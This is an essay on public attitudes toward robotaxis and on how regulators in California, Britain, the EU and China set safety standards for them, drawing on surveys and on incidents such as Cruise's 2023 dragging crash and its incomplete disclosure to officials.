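People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them than people who haven't. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else. In Pew's survey, 40% of riders were extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of non-riders.

Those gaps could arise even if riding changed nobody's mind. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, about 7% of adults had ridden in a self-driving car. If attitudes never changed, about 20% of the people comfortable with the cars must have ridden in one, about eight times the 2.6% rate among the rest. That difference is plausible, since people aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those 65 and older, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely as those with some college.

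Field trials with automated shuttles provide better evidence that experience matters. *An acceptance divergence?*, a study of attitudes in the European Union, cites several in which using the shuttles made people more willing to ride in automated vehicles. But results from slow shuttles may not apply to robotaxis, and people who dislike the technology may not take part in a trial. A company could test this by giving free robotaxi rides to a random half of a group of residents and asking the whole group for their views before and after.

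Living near driverless cars doesn't seem to be enough to win most people over. Los Angeles has more than 900 Waymos, but only 5% of the county's residents had used a driverless service in the previous year, and residents rated its safety from crashes lowest of any form of transport in the survey. They were more positive about its safety from crime. Among women, 21% considered driverless rides safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for rides with human drivers. The absence of a driver could therefore persuade some people to ride even if they still worry about crashes.

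In YouGov's national poll, 22% of people in the West, where robotaxis have operated longest, were very worried about driverless cars, compared with 44% in the Northeast. But the regions differ in many other ways. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) analysed a 2021 survey of more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing the cars, and found that people more familiar with the technology considered it safer. That could be because people who like the technology learn more about it.

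National opinion has barely moved. In two earlier waves of YouGov's *Driverless Cars* poll, 25% and 26% of respondents said they would feel safe as passengers. The rise to 29% could be due to chance.

Riding may also change how people behave in the street. Batur and Pendyala report that riders were about three times as likely as others to say they would cross in front of a self-driving car more readily than a human-driven one. If they do, more pedestrians will cross in front of the cars as use grows. But riders were no less likely than others to want communities to have a say in the technology, so experience may lead people to trust the cars but not to trust the companies to regulate themselves.

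### Why Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb with her underneath. The hit-and-run driver was clearly partly to blame, but few human drivers who knew they had just run someone over would have driven on.

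Koopman predicts in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles* that people will judge self-driving cars by asking of each dramatic crash, "would a human driver have done better?" After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo could say that an attentive driver would have hit the girl harder, but Cruise had no such answer for its car dragging a pedestrian.

Cruise met officials of California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department later said that the video Cruise showed had ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A review by the company's outside lawyers found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff had planned to show the video without commentary, but connection problems disrupted it, and nobody told the officials about the dragging.

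The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It stated in its order that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

The dates suggest that Cruise would not have lost its permits over the first collision alone. Officials knew for eleven days that a robotaxi had hit a badly injured woman, and they let the service continue. The full video then revealed a dangerous software fault and an omission by the company at the same time, so the dates don't show how much each contributed to the loss of the permits.

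In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software. If the software fault had been the only obstacle, the department could have considered restoring the permits soon afterward, but they were still suspended when General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis more than a year later. Federal and state authorities also fined the company, each time for incomplete or false reporting rather than for the crash.

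The dragging was probably enough to justify a pause, because every Cruise car had the same software. The lack of candour probably did more to prolong it. Neither is as easy to blame for the end of the company, since General Motors also cited the cost of expanding the service and growing competition. Cruise had also been in trouble before the crash. In August the department had asked it to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine.

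Other governments' responses also fail to match the number of people hurt.

| Failure | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | one woman seriously injured | suspension of driverless permits |
| Waymo, Santa Monica, January 2026 | minor injuries to a child | federal investigations, but service continued |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan, March 2026 | stranded passengers, no deaths | freeze on new permits in China until July |
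| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | no injuries | order to leave California's freeways |

In the three cases where officials restricted the service, the same fault could have affected many other cars the next day. Investigators have not identified such a fault in Santa Monica. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that regulators care more about whether a failure could spread or recur than about the fleet's average crash rate.

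Passengers have been harder to deter. Waymo's rides in California rose again in September 2026, after the Santa Monica crash and months of news about school buses. But the fleet was also growing, so we can't tell from the total how many people stopped using the service.

### What the law requires

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the clearest comparison with human drivers. Its benchmark is that self-driving cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and it also aims to make the roads safer overall. The phrase "careful and competent" comes from ordinary traffic law, which defines careless driving as driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. British law therefore holds self-driving cars to the same standard it already sets for people, though many drivers fall short of it.

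The benchmark, like Waymo's model of an attentive driver, is hard to turn into a crash rate. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues studied public views of the benchmark for the transport department, and note that people in the sector lack a clear definition of it. A regulator can more easily judge how a car behaves in a particular situation, such as passing a school at drop-off time.

American federal law sets no maximum crash rate for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify their own cars against existing vehicle standards, and no federal agency has to approve the driving software in advance. NHTSA can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, but companies usually file recalls themselves, as Waymo did over how its cars behaved around school buses and closed freeway lanes. A recall doesn't depend on how the cars compare with human drivers, so a company must correct a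 safety defect even if its fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes than people do.

States add their own rules. California can suspend or revoke a company's permit if its cars are unsafe or if the company misleads officials, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 on both grounds. A company with a good crash record can therefore still lose its permission to operate.

The European Union asks for more proof before the cars reach the road. A 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to show that their systems are free of unreasonable risk, and suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a guide. At an average of 30 km/h, that is about 0.54 deaths per 100 million miles, or about half the American rate. At 100 km/h it is about 0.16, so the guide is more than three times as strict per mile on a motorway as in a city.

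No company could demonstrate that rate by driving before launch. It would need about 30 million hours without a death to be 95% confident of meeting the guide. At 30 km/h, that is some 560 million miles, or twice Waymo's driverless total. The manufacturer therefore has to rely largely on simulation, track tests and a reasoned case that it has found the main dangers, so the evidence for meeting a strict limit can be much less certain than a crash record.

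China has relied on local permits and operating conditions. National guidelines from December 2023 let cities approve robotaxis with no staff aboard in set areas if the operator has at least one remote safety officer for every three cars. A fleet of 800 would need about 267 people on duty, enough to handle the surge of requests in the earlier blackout example if they stayed in contact with the cars.

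### Is a stricter standard for machines a bias?

Some of the extra safety people demand of self-driving cars does look like bias. Shariff and colleagues' participants wanted a self-driving ride to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human-driven one to be safer than 68%. They would be passengers in both, so a wish to control the car can't easily explain the difference. Control is a better reason for preferring to drive oneself, because a driver can choose to slow down, stay sober or stay at home. But those choices do little to protect people outside the car.

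People outside the cars never agreed to share the street with robotaxis. Supporters reply that they never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either, and that a safer fleet reduces the danger they didn't choose. The reply is strong as long as the danger falls for them too. If a fleet halved total deaths by protecting its passengers but killed more cyclists, cyclists could fairly object despite the lower total. Waymo's record doesn't support that objection so far, since its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than average drivers would have had.

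Consent also doesn't seem to explain how safe people feel. In YouGov's poll, 29% would feel safe as passengers in a driverless car and 27% as pedestrians in a city with such cars, although only the passengers would have chosen the risk. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a study of German attitudes, found that people imagining themselves as passengers would even accept a higher chance of a collision if it made a worse collision less likely for someone else. A regulator could respect that view by setting limits on the risk to pedestrians and cyclists as well as on crashes as a whole.

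The difficulty of assigning blame is a better reason to hold driverless cars to a stricter standard. When a human driver kills someone through carelessness, a court can punish that person. After Uber's test car killed Herzberg, prosecutors charged the operator and not the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. A driverless car has no operator to charge. The engineers who wrote the software may each have been careful, and a fine may do little to deter a large company. Holding the company to a higher standard in advance could replace some of the deterrence that courts provide. Defenders of equal treatment can answer that a company is easier to deter than a million separate drivers, because one suspension stops its whole fleet. But suspension deters a company only if officials learn what happened, which supports severe penalties for concealment more than it supports requiring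 a lower crash rate.

People also react strongly when something meant to protect them causes harm. Shariff and colleagues cite experiments in which people awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, although the second was safer overall. If robotaxi companies promise safety, the public may be angrier about each death than if the companies had promised cheap rides. A government that acted on such reactions would sometimes choose the option that kills more people. Schneier expects the difference in how people treat deaths caused by computers and by human drivers to shrink as they gain experience with AI accidents.

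The possibility of many cars failing together is enough by itself to justify a stricter standard than the one for human drivers, who don't all get worse overnight because of one company's mistake. Suppose a fleet normally crashes at 20% of the human rate, but a faulty update raises this to five times the human rate for one month before the company corrects it. The fleet's average for the year is still only 60% of the human rate. If the fleet normally crashed at 90% of the human rate, the same faulty update would bring its average for the year to 124%. A large safety margin can therefore keep a fleet safer than human drivers over the year despite a bad update that would wipe out a small margin within weeks.

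Requiring that margin would mean losing lives that a fleet with a smaller margin would have saved. Under a rule requiring cars to be four times as safe as people, a fleet with half the human death rate couldn't operate. If that fleet would have driven a tenth of American miles without adding traffic, the rule would result in about 2,000 more deaths a year. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not offer their ratio as a rule for immediate use. A regulator could prevent some of these deaths by admitting such a fleet in small numbers and letting it grow as its record improves.

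Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that a net reduction in harm is only the starting point. That is right if it means that a good average doesn't excuse a company from fixing known faults, reporting crashes honestly or protecting pedestrians. Societies already expect all three of human drivers or carmakers. It is much harder to justify rejecting a fleet merely because a machine is driving if the fleet meets those conditions and kills half as many people as human drivers would.
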